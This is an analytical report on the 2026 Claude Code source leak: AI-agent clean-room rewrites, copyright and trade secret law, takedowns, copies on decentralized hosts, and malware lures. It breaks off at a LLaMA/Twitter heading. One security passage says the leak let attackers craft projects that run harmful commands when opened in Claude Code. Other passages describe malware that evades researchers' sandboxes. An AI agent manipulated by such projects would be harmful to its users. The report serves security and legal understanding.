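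That is a fair reading of *Altai*. The maintainer also had good evidence, since the new version was less than 1.3 percent similar to the original, according to Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI*. A similar figure would be much weaker evidence that claw-code didn't copy. Chardet was in Python before and after the rewrite, so copied code would have shown up as matching text. In a translation from TypeScript, even the line-by-line version of the approval function above shares almost no complete line with the original.

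### Two agents that share only a specification

The developers of the two-agent Rust rewrite described on Slashdot have a better argument than Jin, because the agent that wrote their program reportedly saw only a specification of the original. They could also have better evidence than a traditional clean room provides, because software can record every file and message an agent receives, and nobody keeps such a record for human programmers. The manager in the office next to Arney's talked with Arney several times a day but, by the manager's own account, did not know that Arney was copying ADAPTER.

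Jenkins relays the objection that the separation between such agents is "architectural, not cognitive". Both may be sessions of the same model, so it is odd to call them two teams. But the law doesn't require two authors, and neither agent counts as one under the human authorship rule. A court would hold the developer responsible for the result and ask whether the new program contains protected expression from the leaked code. A second session doesn't share the first one's context, so that expression could reach the new program only through the specification or the model's training.

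The specification is the more obvious risk. It could describe what the approval function does, as in "Ask before running a command that deletes files", or how it does it, as in "Start a counter called worry at zero, add three points for `rm`, three for `sudo` and one for `format a:`". Given the second description, the new agent would write something very close to the line-by-line version without ever seeing the code. An agent told to be thorough could easily write a specification like that, so someone would have to remove such details before giving it to the new agent.

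Whether a model was trained on the original code is harder to check. Reed Smith asks whether an AI agent can be the clean team if its model may have been trained on that code, and notes that Claude had already been trained on chardet when it rewrote the library. The leaked version of Claude Code was almost certainly too recent to be in the training data of the model behind the Rust project, but newer models could have been trained on copies of the leak. The same procedure would therefore be harder to defend with a model released in late 2026, although a court would still have to compare the programs.

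If the second agent runs on Claude, its version might resemble the original even without copying. Claude wrote most of the original and might choose the same names and structure again because it tends to solve a given problem in the same way. The *Altai* court saw a related problem with human programmers, who may independently arrive at the same efficient design, and gave such similarities no weight.

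Gregg and Koustenis point out that no court has decided whether an AI-assisted rewrite can count as a clean-room rewrite. Existing principles give little reason to reject one just because both teams were AI agents, provided that the specification describes only what the software does and the second model had not learned the original code.

### Fair use

If claw-code copies protected expression, its makers could still argue fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

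*Sega* is the main precedent for studying someone else's code. Accolade wanted its video games to run on Sega's Genesis console, so it bought a console and three game cartridges, converted the cartridges' code into readable form and wrote a manual describing what the console required. It then wrote its own games, which contained 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code out of at least 500,000. The Ninth Circuit found that the copying was fair because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to learn the requirements. The ruling covered only the copying done to study the code, and Sega could still claim that the finished games infringed.

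Claw-code's makers would have trouble using this precedent. Accolade made games for Sega's console, whereas claw-code does the same job as Claude Code. The leaked source was also not the only way to learn what Claude Code does, since anyone could run the program and watch it, and other developers had already built coding agents without the leak. *Sega* would be more useful to a developer who needed one detail from the leaked code to make an add-on work.

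How a developer got the code might also matter. Atari obtained the source code of 10NES by falsely telling the Copyright Office that it needed a copy for a lawsuit. Judge Rader held that fair use requires an authorized copy, so Atari couldn't claim fair use for anything it copied from that source code. Freire similarly thinks that using leaked, unpublished code weakens a fair use defense. But Anthropic published version 2.1.88 itself, and nobody tricked it into doing so. A developer who downloaded that version from npm has a better argument than Atari had, or than somebody who took the code from an unauthorized copy on GitHub. Since the Atari decision, the Supreme Court has also expressed doubt that a copier's good faith matters to fair use.

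The most favorable precedent for rewrites is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code (0.4 percent of the 2.86 million at issue) from the Java SE software platform for its Android phones. These lines named and organized the tasks that programmers could call on, and copying them let people who knew Java use commands they had already learned. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The Court assumed that copyright protected the copied lines and held that Google's copying was fair use.

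This would probably allow a rewrite to keep the commands that Claude Code users type, so they can switch without relearning them. It gives much less support to translating the code that carries out those commands, because Google wrote its own code for that part. Google also had about 100 engineers work for more than three years on a platform for a different kind of device, while claw-code runs on the same computers as Claude Code.

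The Supreme Court made it harder to justify such similar uses in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The foundation had licensed a magazine to use Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that the portrait and the photograph served substantially the same purpose in a magazine, so the purpose of the use did not favor the foundation, despite Warhol's new style. A coding agent translated into Rust still serves as a coding agent, and Jenkins doubts that claw-code is transformative enough after this decision.

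The effect on the market is less clear. Freire argues that a close rewrite lets rivals avoid the cost of developing a similar product. But Claw-code is free, and people who connect it to Claude still pay Anthropic, though they can just as easily connect it to a competitor's model. Fair use looks like a weak defense for a close translation, and Claw-code's makers would do better to show that they copied nothing protected.

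### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the charge of inconsistency

Anthropic has also argued for fair use, as the defendant in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where authors sued it for using their books to train its models. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote, in a passage Ball quotes. But Anthropic had also downloaded hundreds of thousands of pirated books for an internal library. It argued that their origin shouldn't matter if it eventually put them to a transformative use. Alsup rejected this argument and left the claims over the pirated copies for trial.

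Anthropic settled before the trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and a federal judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

Ball, who has two books covered by the settlement, argues that the takedown at least somewhat contradicts Anthropic's position in that case. The company had claimed that it could use pirated books for a transformative purpose, but it then used copyright to restrict the use of its own leaked code. Ball sees the contradiction as especially clear if Anthropic were to act against a company that used the leaked code to improve its own models.

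Freire replies that the two positions are not formally inconsistent, because training a model is different from copying leaked code to recreate a competing product. This argument is convincing for the 97 repositories that stayed offline. Their owners had republished Anthropic's program for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic never argued that it could republish the authors' books.

The reply is weaker for people who only learn from the leaked code. A developer who reads it and then writes a substantially different program is doing roughly what Alsup described. If Anthropic objected that the developer had used an unauthorized copy, it would be relying on the principle it opposed in *Bartz*. Anthropic has not publicly made that argument against anyone, so Ball's criticism applies mainly to something the company might do.

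Anthropic has also argued fair use in a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at one hearing, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of AI output at issue. The distinction between training and republishing may help Anthropic less in that case, because reproducing lyrics for users is much closer to republishing them.

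## What trade secret law adds

Copyright gives Anthropic no claim against a competitor who learns a technique from the leaked code and then writes a different program. Trade secret law might, because it protects useful information, including methods and plans, and not only the way it is written. But it protects information only while it is secret, and Anthropic had published the code. A claim against someone who first read the code weeks after the leak would probably fail. Anthropic's best claims are against people who used or spread the code in the first hours, knowing its release was an accident.

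### What counts as a trade secret, and as taking one

The main federal trade secret law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under the United States Code (*Definitions*, 2021), information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The design of an unreleased feature such as KAIROS would easily have met the second condition on March 30.

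The owner must also show that the defendant misappropriated the secret, which usually involves "improper means" such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. Reverse engineering and other lawful ways of getting information don't count. Downloading version 2.1.88 from npm wasn't improper, because Anthropic had set up that channel for the public.

A separate rule covers secrets acquired "by accident or mistake". A person may not disclose or use such a secret without consent if, before a "material change" in their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a trade secret and that they had acquired it that way. The Act doesn't define "material change". Suppose a developer finds readable code in a package, assumes it is open source and spends six months building a product on it. A warning from the owner would probably come too late after those six months, but in time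 if it arrived the day after the developer found the code.

The Innovation Attorney omits this rule from its list of what counts as misappropriation, although the rule fits the leak better than any other part of the definition. It is still uncertain whether the rule covers somebody who downloaded the code on purpose, because the mistake was Anthropic's and the Act doesn't specify whose mistake counts.

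### Why send a notice that may not work

Because liability depends on what people knew and when, a company has a reason to send notices even if it expects most copies to stay online. In *Reasonable Measures to Protect Trade Secrets in a Digital Environment*, Cundiff (2009) advises owners to immediately notify both the person who posted a secret and the website. The owner can then argue that, from that date, both had "reason to know" they weren't allowed to display it. Prompt notices also make it harder for a later defendant to argue that the owner had stopped caring about secrecy. Anthropic's notices after the 2025 leak could help it in the same way.

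Cundiff also suggests warning the public. When parts of Windows leaked in 2004, Microsoft set up alerts that appeared when users searched for the code on file-sharing networks. After a misconfigured server exposed some of Facebook's code in 2007, a Facebook executive publicly asked people not to distribute it further. But such warnings can draw attention to the leak.

Owners often use copyright notices to get leaked trade secrets taken down because trade secret law has no takedown procedure. *Introducing A Take-Down for Trade Secrets on the Internet* (Rowe, 2007) explains that an owner needs a court order to force the removal of a secret. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?*, federal trade secret claims against the host probably fail under Section 230, which protects websites from many claims over what their users post. A host therefore risks less by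 ignoring a trade secret complaint than by ignoring a copyright complaint.

Anthropic's notice is fairly weak evidence of an effort to protect secrets. In it, Anthropic claimed copyright, which also covers works that anyone can read, so recipients wouldn't necessarily learn that the code was confidential. Many recipients also didn't have the code. In the statement Ghaffary and Anderson quote, Anthropic called the code "internal" but, unlike Facebook, didn't ask the public to stop sharing it. Developers probably learned that the release was a mistake more from news coverage than from the notice.

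A notice sent after a leak also cannot prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret before it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic sent its notice to support a trade secret claim, and wanting the copies removed was a sufficient reason to send it.

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic put the code on a public registry itself, about a year after exposing an earlier version in a similar way. Nolan reports that days before the second leak, it had also left close to 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. A defendant would use these incidents to argue that Anthropic's precautions were inadequate. The Innovation Attorney expects a court to see the repeated packaging failure as a systemic problem.

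The closest precedent is *Arkeyo, LLC v. Cummins Allison Corporation* (2017), in which Judge Anita Brody applied Illinois law. Arkeyo wrote software for coin-counting machines and accused Cummins, which made the machines, of taking its trade secrets. But Arkeyo had kept the software on its own website for fifteen months. No link led to the page, but anyone who typed in its address, which ended in "new_software", could download everything without a password.

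Most of the files held machine code rather than readable source code. Brody decided this didn't matter because a free program could turn the machine code back into source code, which she compared to translating French into English. Arkeyo's confidentiality agreements didn't help either, since it had given the software to people who had never signed one. She found that the software was no longer a trade secret and refused to stop Cummins from selling its machines.

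Anthropic's position is better than Arkeyo's in two ways. Arkeyo posted its software deliberately and left it up for more than a year, whereas Anthropic exposed its code by mistake and soon withdrew the package. Anthropic also normally obscured its code with a bundler, and Brody criticized Arkeyo for not taking any such step. But her reasoning suggests that anything people could easily read in the compressed program, such as the prompts, was never secret.

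Some courts have been stricter about accidental disclosure. Berkman Klein Center's *What are case law examples involving the loss of trade secret status* quotes an appeals court opinion from a 1985 customer list case, under which disclosure ends trade secret status "even if inadvertent or accidental". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1127* cites a ruling that an anonymous internet posting can end secrecy even if online only very briefly.

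### What Anthropic could answer

Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a software case in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found employees' confidentiality agreements sufficient for the owner's claim to proceed. Anthropic almost certainly has such agreements, and it kept the readable code in a private repository. A court could decide that one or even two bad releases don't cancel those precautions.

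Secrecy doesn't have to be absolute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of the law, a limited disclosure may leave a secret intact if the recipients keep it to themselves.

Courts have applied this to leaked source code. In *United States of America v. William P. Genovese, Jr*, prosecutors charged Genovese with selling the Windows code that leaked in 2004. An investigator for Microsoft had bought it from him for $20. Genovese argued that the code was already public when he found it online. Judge William Pauley refused to dismiss the charge, holding that a temporary or accidental release doesn't end protection unless the information becomes "generally known". Genovese had told buyers they would have to "look hard" to find the code elsewhere.

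In *Silicon Image*, a 2008 case that Cundiff describes, a third party had posted parts of a company's source code on a Chinese website. The court found that the posting hadn't made the code generally known, because apparently no competitor had seen or used it and the excerpts may not have revealed enough to be useful. The defendant had even offered a bounty for information about the program.

These rulings help owners whose secrets few people have seen. Claude Code's source was easy to find on March 31, when Chaofan Shou's widely read post linked to it. Congress also changed the federal definition of a trade secret in 2016, so it now depends on what people who could profit from the information know, not on what the public knows. For Claude Code, those people are mainly developers of other coding agents, who were probably among the first to download the source.

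### *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*

The DeCSS case is the best guide to what happens when an owner acts against a secret that is already spreading. Film companies encrypted DVDs with the Content Scrambling System (CSS) so that only licensed players could show them. Manufacturers received the keys under agreements to keep the technology confidential. Apparently nobody had a license to make DVD drives for Linux, a free operating system, so its users couldn't watch DVDs on their computers. By July 1999, programmers on Slashdot were discussing how to get around CSS.

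On October 6, 1999, DeCSS, a program that could unlock DVDs, appeared online. Its presumed author, Jon Johansen of Norway, was thought to have worked out the method from software made by Xing, a licensed company whose user agreement prohibited reverse engineering. A readable version followed about three weeks later. Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user, read about DeCSS on Slashdot and put a copy on his website.

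Lawyers for the film industry learned of DeCSS on October 25 and sent 66 demand letters between November 4 and 23. About 25 of the sites came down. On December 27 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued Bunner and every other operator it could identify. By then it had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries, and about 93 were still up. The lawsuit set off a campaign to spread the program further. Protesters handed out diskettes at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to distribute it.

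In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. He reasoned that people who stole secrets could otherwise destroy them by publishing them as quickly and widely as possible. An appeals court reversed the order on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court of California disagreed in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003). It held that the order didn't violate free speech if trade secret law justified it, and told the lower court to decide whether trade secret law did. Justice Moreno would have ruled for Bunner without sending the case back.

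The California Court of Appeal, in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), ruled for Bunner again, this time on trade secret grounds. It accepted that a trade secret can survive being posted online if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient" that competitors don't learn of it. But DeCSS had spread quickly to an eager audience, and by early November online magazines were telling readers they could download it. The association couldn't show when Bunner had posted his copy, so it couldn't show that there was still a secret for him to disclose. There was also no secret left for an order against further disclosure to protect.

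The association had argued that Bunner was liable because he should have known that the program was improperly obtained. The court replied that in a well-publicized case, this reasoning would make almost anyone liable for passing the information on.

The court wrote that CSS "may have lost its trade secret status", but it did not find that DeCSS had ended the secret for good. It stressed that it was reviewing a temporary order on a limited record. It also left open the possibility of damages against whoever first misappropriates a secret, even after the secret becomes public.

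The demand letters did little to help the association's case against Bunner. The appeals court found that none of the listed letters was addressed to him or his site, although the state supreme court had described him as refusing to comply with a notice. An owner who relies on a warning has to prove that the defendant received it or knew the facts some other way.

Anthropic sent its notice on the day of the leak, while the film industry sent its notice ten days after learning of its own. But Anthropic's code spread much faster than DeCSS, and the association could at least argue that somebody had broken an agreement to get its secret, whereas Anthropic released its code itself. *Bunner* is therefore a strong precedent for people who came to the leaked code late.

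### Three people who might face a claim

A stranger who downloaded the package on March 31 did nothing wrong by downloading or reading it. FindLaw's *Confidential Trade Secret* quotes a judge who found no misconduct in merely downloading information from the internet. The accident rule doesn't change this, since it covers only disclosing or using a secret.

Anthropic would have a better claim if the stranger knew about the mistake and uploaded the code to GitHub that morning. FindLaw raises the possible argument that a secret survives briefly after it is posted, until it is widely downloaded. Anthropic would have to prove that the code was still secret when the stranger uploaded it, which would be difficult if thousands of people already had it. GitHub's records could at least establish the time of the upload, which the DVD association couldn't do for Bunner's copy.

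A rival's engineer who read a copy in May almost certainly knew that Anthropic had released the code by accident, but by then it probably contained no secrets left to misuse. Anthropic could argue that nobody had noticed some detail in the 512,000 lines, but a detail that any competitor could readily look up is hard to call secret. If the engineer copied the code itself, Anthropic might still have a copyright claim.

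According to The Innovation Attorney, the most viable trade secret claim is against people who knowingly used the leak to build competing products. That claim is more convincing against a company that started on March 31 than against one that started in May. A Restatement passage that the California appeals court quoted allows an order taking away a wrongdoer's head start even after the secret is out.

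**A developer who only used claw-code** faces the least risk. In *Silvaco*, a California court distinguished running a program from taking its source code, comparing the customer to someone who eats a pie without getting the recipe. Sunstein's *Overzealous trade secret plaintiff gets his just desserts* notes that this protects customers even if they know the owner has accused the product's maker. Claw-code's users differ from those customers because they can read its source, but anyone who did so after the first day or so was reading something that tens of thousands of people had already bookmarked.

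### What Anthropic would have to prove

In any of these cases, Anthropic would first have to name its secrets. Venable points out that courts increasingly expect reasonable specificity, so "the source code of Claude Code" would probably not be enough. Anthropic might instead identify a particular method for managing memory. It would then have to show that the compressed program hadn't already revealed the method and that competitors didn't know it when the defendant used it. It would also need evidence of its precautions before the leak and of what the defendant knew.

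How much secrecy software keeps after a company distributes it to users is still unsettled. Farella Braun + Martel's *'Honeypot' Suit Spotlights Nuances of Trade Secret Law* describes a lawsuit that the payments company Knot filed two weeks before the leak. Knot had planted a meaningless 37-character string in its code and says the same string appeared in a competitor's code. The competitor's technology chief testified that he could download the file containing the string from a public web address. Knot replied that it used firewalls, encryption and terms of service to protect its code. In April, the judge denied Knot's request for a preliminary order as moot, without a public explanation.

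Anthropic keeps its trade secret claims over material the leak didn't expose, including Claude's weights and code written since March, as long as it keeps that material secret.

Anthropic would also have to be careful about combining a trade secret claim with a copyright lawsuit, because registering a copyright normally involves giving the Copyright Office a copy of the work. In July 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that a machinery company had lost any secrets in at least 23 technical drawings by depositing them there, apparently without redactions, according to Schwimmer Legal's *How not to plead a trade secrets cause in the Fourth Circuit* (2025). Anthropic could avoid this because the Copyright Office lets software owners black out trade secrets in what they deposit, but it would have to decide which parts of the program were still worth hiding after thousands of people had downloaded it.

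## Where the leaked code went after the takedown

Copies of the leaked code were still on GitHub days after the takedown, and a modified version later received tens of thousands of stars there. Anthropic could have asked GitHub to remove them all. Copies on decentralized services or people's own computers are much harder to remove because no single company can delete them.

### How long copies stayed online

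On April 1, PiunikaWeb noted that the original leaked files had become harder to find. IBTimes UK reported the same day that people could still find the code online in various forms. By April 3, the security company Zscaler had written that it was available across "hundreds of public repositories".

That number is doubtful. In the same post, Zscaler repeated star and fork counts that most likely belong to claw-code, so it may have counted rewrites as copies. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, gives a smaller number. It reports 104 GitHub repositories that matched related keywords and were created within seven days of the leak. Trend Micro was looking for malware and doesn't report how many of the 104 held the leaked code. Its search would also have missed any copy with an unrelated name.

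IBTimes UK also argued that nobody can realistically erase the code, because of decentralized storage and torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another. This prediction is probably right, since anyone who kept the files can upload them again, though the article doesn't identify a torrent that contained the code. But the files could still be hard for a stranger to find in December. The known sightings of unmodified copies all date from the first days of April.

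### New uploads to GitHub

Anyone who had saved the code could upload it to GitHub as a new project, outside the fork network that GitHub had disabled. The DMCA also covers such a copy, but Anthropic has to find it and name it in a notice. In March 2025, Anthropic had to send separate notices for two unconnected repositories.

A notice also doesn't prevent new uploads, because the DMCA doesn't require hosts to search for them. GitHub's own rules are stricter. In the introduction to its public archive of notices, GitHub warns that re-posting exactly the same content after a takedown, without going through its formal process, violates its terms of service. GitHub could therefore remove an identical copy without a new notice if somebody reported it, but it is less clear whether the rule covers modified versions.

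GitHub owns npm and handles copyright complaints about both sites. Users can't edit a published package, so under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub disables the whole package when it receives a complaint about part of it. If someone had hidden the leaked files in a larger package, a complaint would have taken the whole package offline until the publisher removed those files.

The best-known adaptation of the leaked files is OpenClaude. AI Productivity's *OpenClaude Forks Leaked Claude Code* reports that a developer using the name Gitlawb changed the part of the leaked source that chooses a model, so the program also works with models from OpenAI, Google and others. SourcePulse's *openclaude* lists the GitHub project as having 27,821 stars one month after its creation. If OpenClaude began with the leak, that listing dates from the end of April at the earliest.

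Neither source is strong, and the developer may since have replaced some of the leaked files. But if the description is accurate, Anthropic would have a much simpler copyright complaint against OpenClaude than against claw-code, because OpenClaude started from Anthropic's own files. It resembles OpenAGI, the modified version that GitHub disabled at Anthropic's request in 2025.

### Codeberg and other hosts abroad

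Codeberg, a code host run by a nonprofit association in Berlin, isn't subject to the DMCA. Anthropic could still report a copy there, because German copyright law protects foreign programs and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content. A host that knows about such content must remove it promptly or risk liability.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the host more responsibility for judging a complaint than the DMCA does. A notice counts as making the host aware of a violation only if a careful host could recognize the violation without a detailed legal examination. A plain copy of Claude Code would easily meet that standard, since Anthropic had publicly confirmed the leak, but a rewrite in another programming language probably wouldn't.

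If a foreign host ignored the complaint, Anthropic could sue in the host's country or use the DMCA's procedure for search engines to ask Google to remove the page from its results. Removal from search results would leave the copy online, but fewer people would find it.

Independent operators maintain mirrors of Software Heritage, an archive of public source code based in France. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* explains that removing something from the main archive doesn't automatically remove it from the mirrors, because each mirror is subject to its own country's law. There is no known evidence that the archive holds the leaked code, but a copyright owner might have to complain several times about one file archived there.

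### Gitlawb and decentralized storage

Gitlawb is also the name of a network that hosts code on many independently run servers. According to thisonedev, a developer's site, Gitlawb promised to permanently store all projects on three decentralized networks and said no DMCA notice could delete them. Gitlawb made this promise after GitHub removed code belonging to an AI agent called Clawnch, so it isn't evidence that Gitlawb hosts the Claude Code leak.

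The promise also goes beyond what the software does by default. Gitlawb's instructions for running a node describe storage on the operator's own disk. Cloud storage and copies on IPFS and Arweave, two of the three decentralized networks, are optional. Gitlawb may turn on all of these options on its own nodes, but other operators don't have to.

| Where a copy is stored | Who could remove it | Where a notice stops working |
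|---|---|---|
| The operator's disk | The operator | The operator is anonymous or in another country |
| Rented cloud storage | The operator or the cloud company | The operator moves the files to another company |
| IPFS | Anyone storing the files, but only their own copy | Other people store the same files |
| Arweave | Each storage provider, but only its own copy | Some providers keep the files |

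A takedown notice could therefore work well against a project on a single node, particularly one hosted by an American cloud company, but it works badly once several strangers store the files. Gitlawb's users also identify themselves with cryptographic keys instead of accounts, so Anthropic might not learn whom to sue.

OpenClaude doesn't depend on any of this protection. Its listing points to GitHub, where a single notice could take it offline.

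### Copies on private computers

Removing the package from npm and taking down the GitHub copies did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Some companies automatically keep copies of npm packages for their own programmers, so version 2.1.88 may have stayed on the servers of companies that never checked for it.

The DMCA's takedown procedure doesn't help with private copies because there is no host to notify. Anthropic would have to identify each person who has a copy and sue for copyright infringement. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies, but people who got the package directly from Anthropic could argue that their download was lawful. A lawsuit would be worth the cost only against somebody who was using the code commercially or uploading it again.

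### Whether Anthropic sent more notices

There are no known reports that Anthropic sent another takedown notice to GitHub or any other host over the leaked code between April and December 2026. Its last known step was the partial retraction of April 1.

This is fairly weak evidence that it sent none. Journalists cover very few of the notices that GitHub publishes, so one listing five new uploads could easily have gone unreported, and other hosts may not publish notices at all. The security companies Zscaler and Trend Micro both refer to "notices" in the plural, but they were writing in the first days after the leak and probably meant the notice that disabled the 8,100 repositories.

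OpenClaude's survival suggests that Anthropic wasn't pursuing every copy, since it had more than 27,000 stars and was easy to find. As with claw-code, Anthropic's reasons aren't public.

### Fake copies that carried malware

Criminals quickly exploited interest in the leak. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer a working version of Claude Code, rebuilt from the leaked source, with unlocked business features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported on April 3 that the result had since disappeared.

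The download was a Windows program that installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the session tokens that keep users logged in to websites. GhostSocks routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer, which hides where that traffic comes from.

Trend Micro found that the program avoided detection by checking for signs that it was running on a security researcher's test machine, such as particular user names or virtual hardware, and quitting if it found any. Otherwise it could turn off several protections in Windows Defender and open network ports for the attackers. Vidar looked up the address of its control server on a Steam profile and a Telegram channel, so the attackers could change servers without changing the malware.

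The same attackers had probably been running the campaign since February 2026. They used the names of more than 25 products, including GitHub Copilot and a YouTube downloader, and added Claude Code within a day of the leak. When GitHub blocked one of their accounts, they continued under an almost identical name.

Nobody has published a count of victims. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) reports 533 downloads of the latest archive as of April 7. Some of the people who downloaded it may have been researchers, and others may never have run the program. Total downloads were probably well above 533, because the attackers had replaced at least two earlier archives whose download counts are lost. The first of these was online for about four days, when interest in the leak was highest.

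Most projects that advertised the leak were apparently not part of this campaign. Trend Micro confirmed malware in only two of the 104 repositories it found, though the others were not necessarily safe.

### Whether the takedown drove people to the fakes

The takedown may have helped the attackers. Someone whose bookmarked copy had vanished might search Google for another and click the first result. After a takedown, a fake repository that is new and unfamiliar also looks less suspicious.

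The takedown didn't start the campaign, however. Trend Micro lists the first fake archive as online from 14:05 "PST" on March 31. If that means US Pacific time, it was late afternoon or early evening in New York. But it may mean Philippine Standard Time, because in Pacific time another entry would have the second archive going offline before it went online. The first archive would then have appeared at about 2 a.m. in New York, which is surprisingly early for a response to the leak. Either way, it was available before people noticed the takedown on April 1.

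Trend Micro attributes the attackers' success to the publicity around the leak and doesn't blame the takedown. To show that the takedown increased downloads, researchers would need daily counts from before and after it, or records of how visitors reached the repository, but the early counts are gone. By April 7, the repository had 1,060 forks but only 838 stars. This unusual ratio might mean that people were saving copies in case GitHub removed the repository, or that the attackers created the forks themselves to make the project look popular.

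### What people did with the code

Apart from OpenClaude, the clearest reported use of the leaked code was to fix a bug in Claude Code. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, quotes a Reddit user who gave the source to OpenAI's Codex to find out why Claude Code was using up tokens so quickly. The user reported finding the cause and fixing it. Kilo doesn't mention any independent check, but the post received more than 1,800 upvotes, so the problem was evidently familiar to others. Theo, one of the developers whose lawful forks GitHub disabled, argued that bugs like this would be trivial to find if Anthropic published the code.

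Other developers studied the design. Kilo reports that the largest Reddit discussion, with more than 3,700 upvotes, was about what the code could teach people building similar tools that use models running on their own computers. The discussion shows interest in the architecture, but not that anyone built a product from it.

No established competitor is known to have used the code. On the day of the leak, Nolan suggested that rivals could reverse-engineer Claude Code, and some of the contents would have been useful to them. Trend Micro describes a mechanism that inserts fake tool definitions into Claude Code's traffic to prevent competitors from training their own models on it. Competitors who knew about this could try to filter out the fakes. But a company that did so would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no competitor used the code.

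Security researchers examined the code openly. Zscaler warned that the leak made two known vulnerabilities in Claude Code easier to exploit, because attackers could now see exactly how the program handles permissions and automatic commands. They could then build a project that runs harmful commands when somebody opens it in Claude Code. The attacks that Zscaler and Trend Micro documented were much simpler and used only the leak's name to get people to download a file.

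## What other takedowns show about containing a leak

GitHub kept 97 repositories offline at Anthropic's request, but other copies of the leaked code and the rewrites survived. Whether Anthropic contained the leak depends on its goal. Four other cases show which goals are realistic: an encryption key for films in 2007, Meta's LLaMA language model and Twitter's source code in 2023, and the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* in November 2026.

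### Four aims of containment

The owner of leaked material may want to:

- restore secrecy, so that nobody who could profit from the material still has it
- make copies hard to find, so that a casual searcher gives up
- stop open commercial use, so that no company dares to build a product on the material
- slow the spread long enough to do something useful, such as changing passwords or fixing security holes

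Secrecy is the hardest aim to achieve, because a single copy in a competitor's hands defeats it. The other aims can be met even if some copies stay online. A copy on an obscure server hardly matters to an owner who mainly wants the files out of Google's top results, and a cautious company will avoid leaked files even if they are easy to download. The aims can also conflict, since a public legal threat may deter companies from using the files but also make more people aware that they exist.

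### How likely a copy is to survive

Suppose an owner finds 97 copies of a leak and has a 99 percent chance of removing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^97, or about 62 percent. If the chance of removing each copy is 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 9 percent.

| Chance of removing each copy | At least one of 97 survives | At least one of 1,000 survives |
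|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real probabilities, but they show why even a high removal rate can fail to restore secrecy.

However, GitHub links forks of the same repository and can disable them together, so the copies are not independent. If it disables a whole fork network with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise leaves it alone, the chance that any of the 97 copies survives is only 1 percent. The average number of surviving copies is still slightly less than one, but either all 97 survive or none do, which is much better for an owner who needs every copy gone.

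This makes it attractive to ask GitHub to remove a whole network of forks, but doing so also removes lawful forks, as it did on April 1.

Removing a whole network of copies from GitHub doesn't restore secrecy if one person has saved the files on a laptop. Takedown notices don't reach that copy, so it will almost certainly never be removed.

The fourth aim is to slow the spread. If the number of copies doubles every hour, removing 90 percent of them sets the spread back by about 3.3 hours, and removing 99 percent sets it back by about 6.6 hours. That may be enough time to change a password, but it helps little if the owner has no use for the delay.

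### A key that fit on a T-shirt

Film companies encrypted HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with AACS, the successor to the DVD encryption that DeCSS had defeated. In February 2007 a hacker found a 16-byte number that unlocked the discs released up to then. In April the film industry's trade association and the organization that licensed AACS began sending letters to websites that had published the number.

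On May 1 Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, deleted posts containing the key. Its users reposted the key faster than the staff could remove it, and Digg stopped deleting the posts that evening. A Google search for the key returned 9,410 results on the afternoon of May 1 and nearly 300,000 the next morning. John Marcotte, an artist, designed a flag whose colors encoded most of the key.

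The letters didn't keep the key secret or make it hard to find. They didn't stop commercial use either, since SlySoft, a company in Antigua, kept selling software for copying the discs.

The licensing organization's technical remedy was to use a different key for new discs. The first discs with a new key went on sale in late May, but hackers published that key within days. The old key still worked on discs people already owned.

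Anthropic could only partly use this remedy. A company can replace a leaked password or rewrite a program until the leaked version is out of date, but competitors who have read its designs or seen its product plans will still know them.

Smaller leaks are also harder to contain. People can print 16 bytes on a T-shirt or read them aloud. Claude Code's source map was 59.8 megabytes, which takes about five seconds to download over a 100-megabit connection. A 200-gigabyte game takes almost four and a half hours on the same connection. A takedown within an hour might therefore interrupt most downloads of the game, but almost everyone who wanted Claude Code would already have it.

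### LLaMA and Twitter in March 2023

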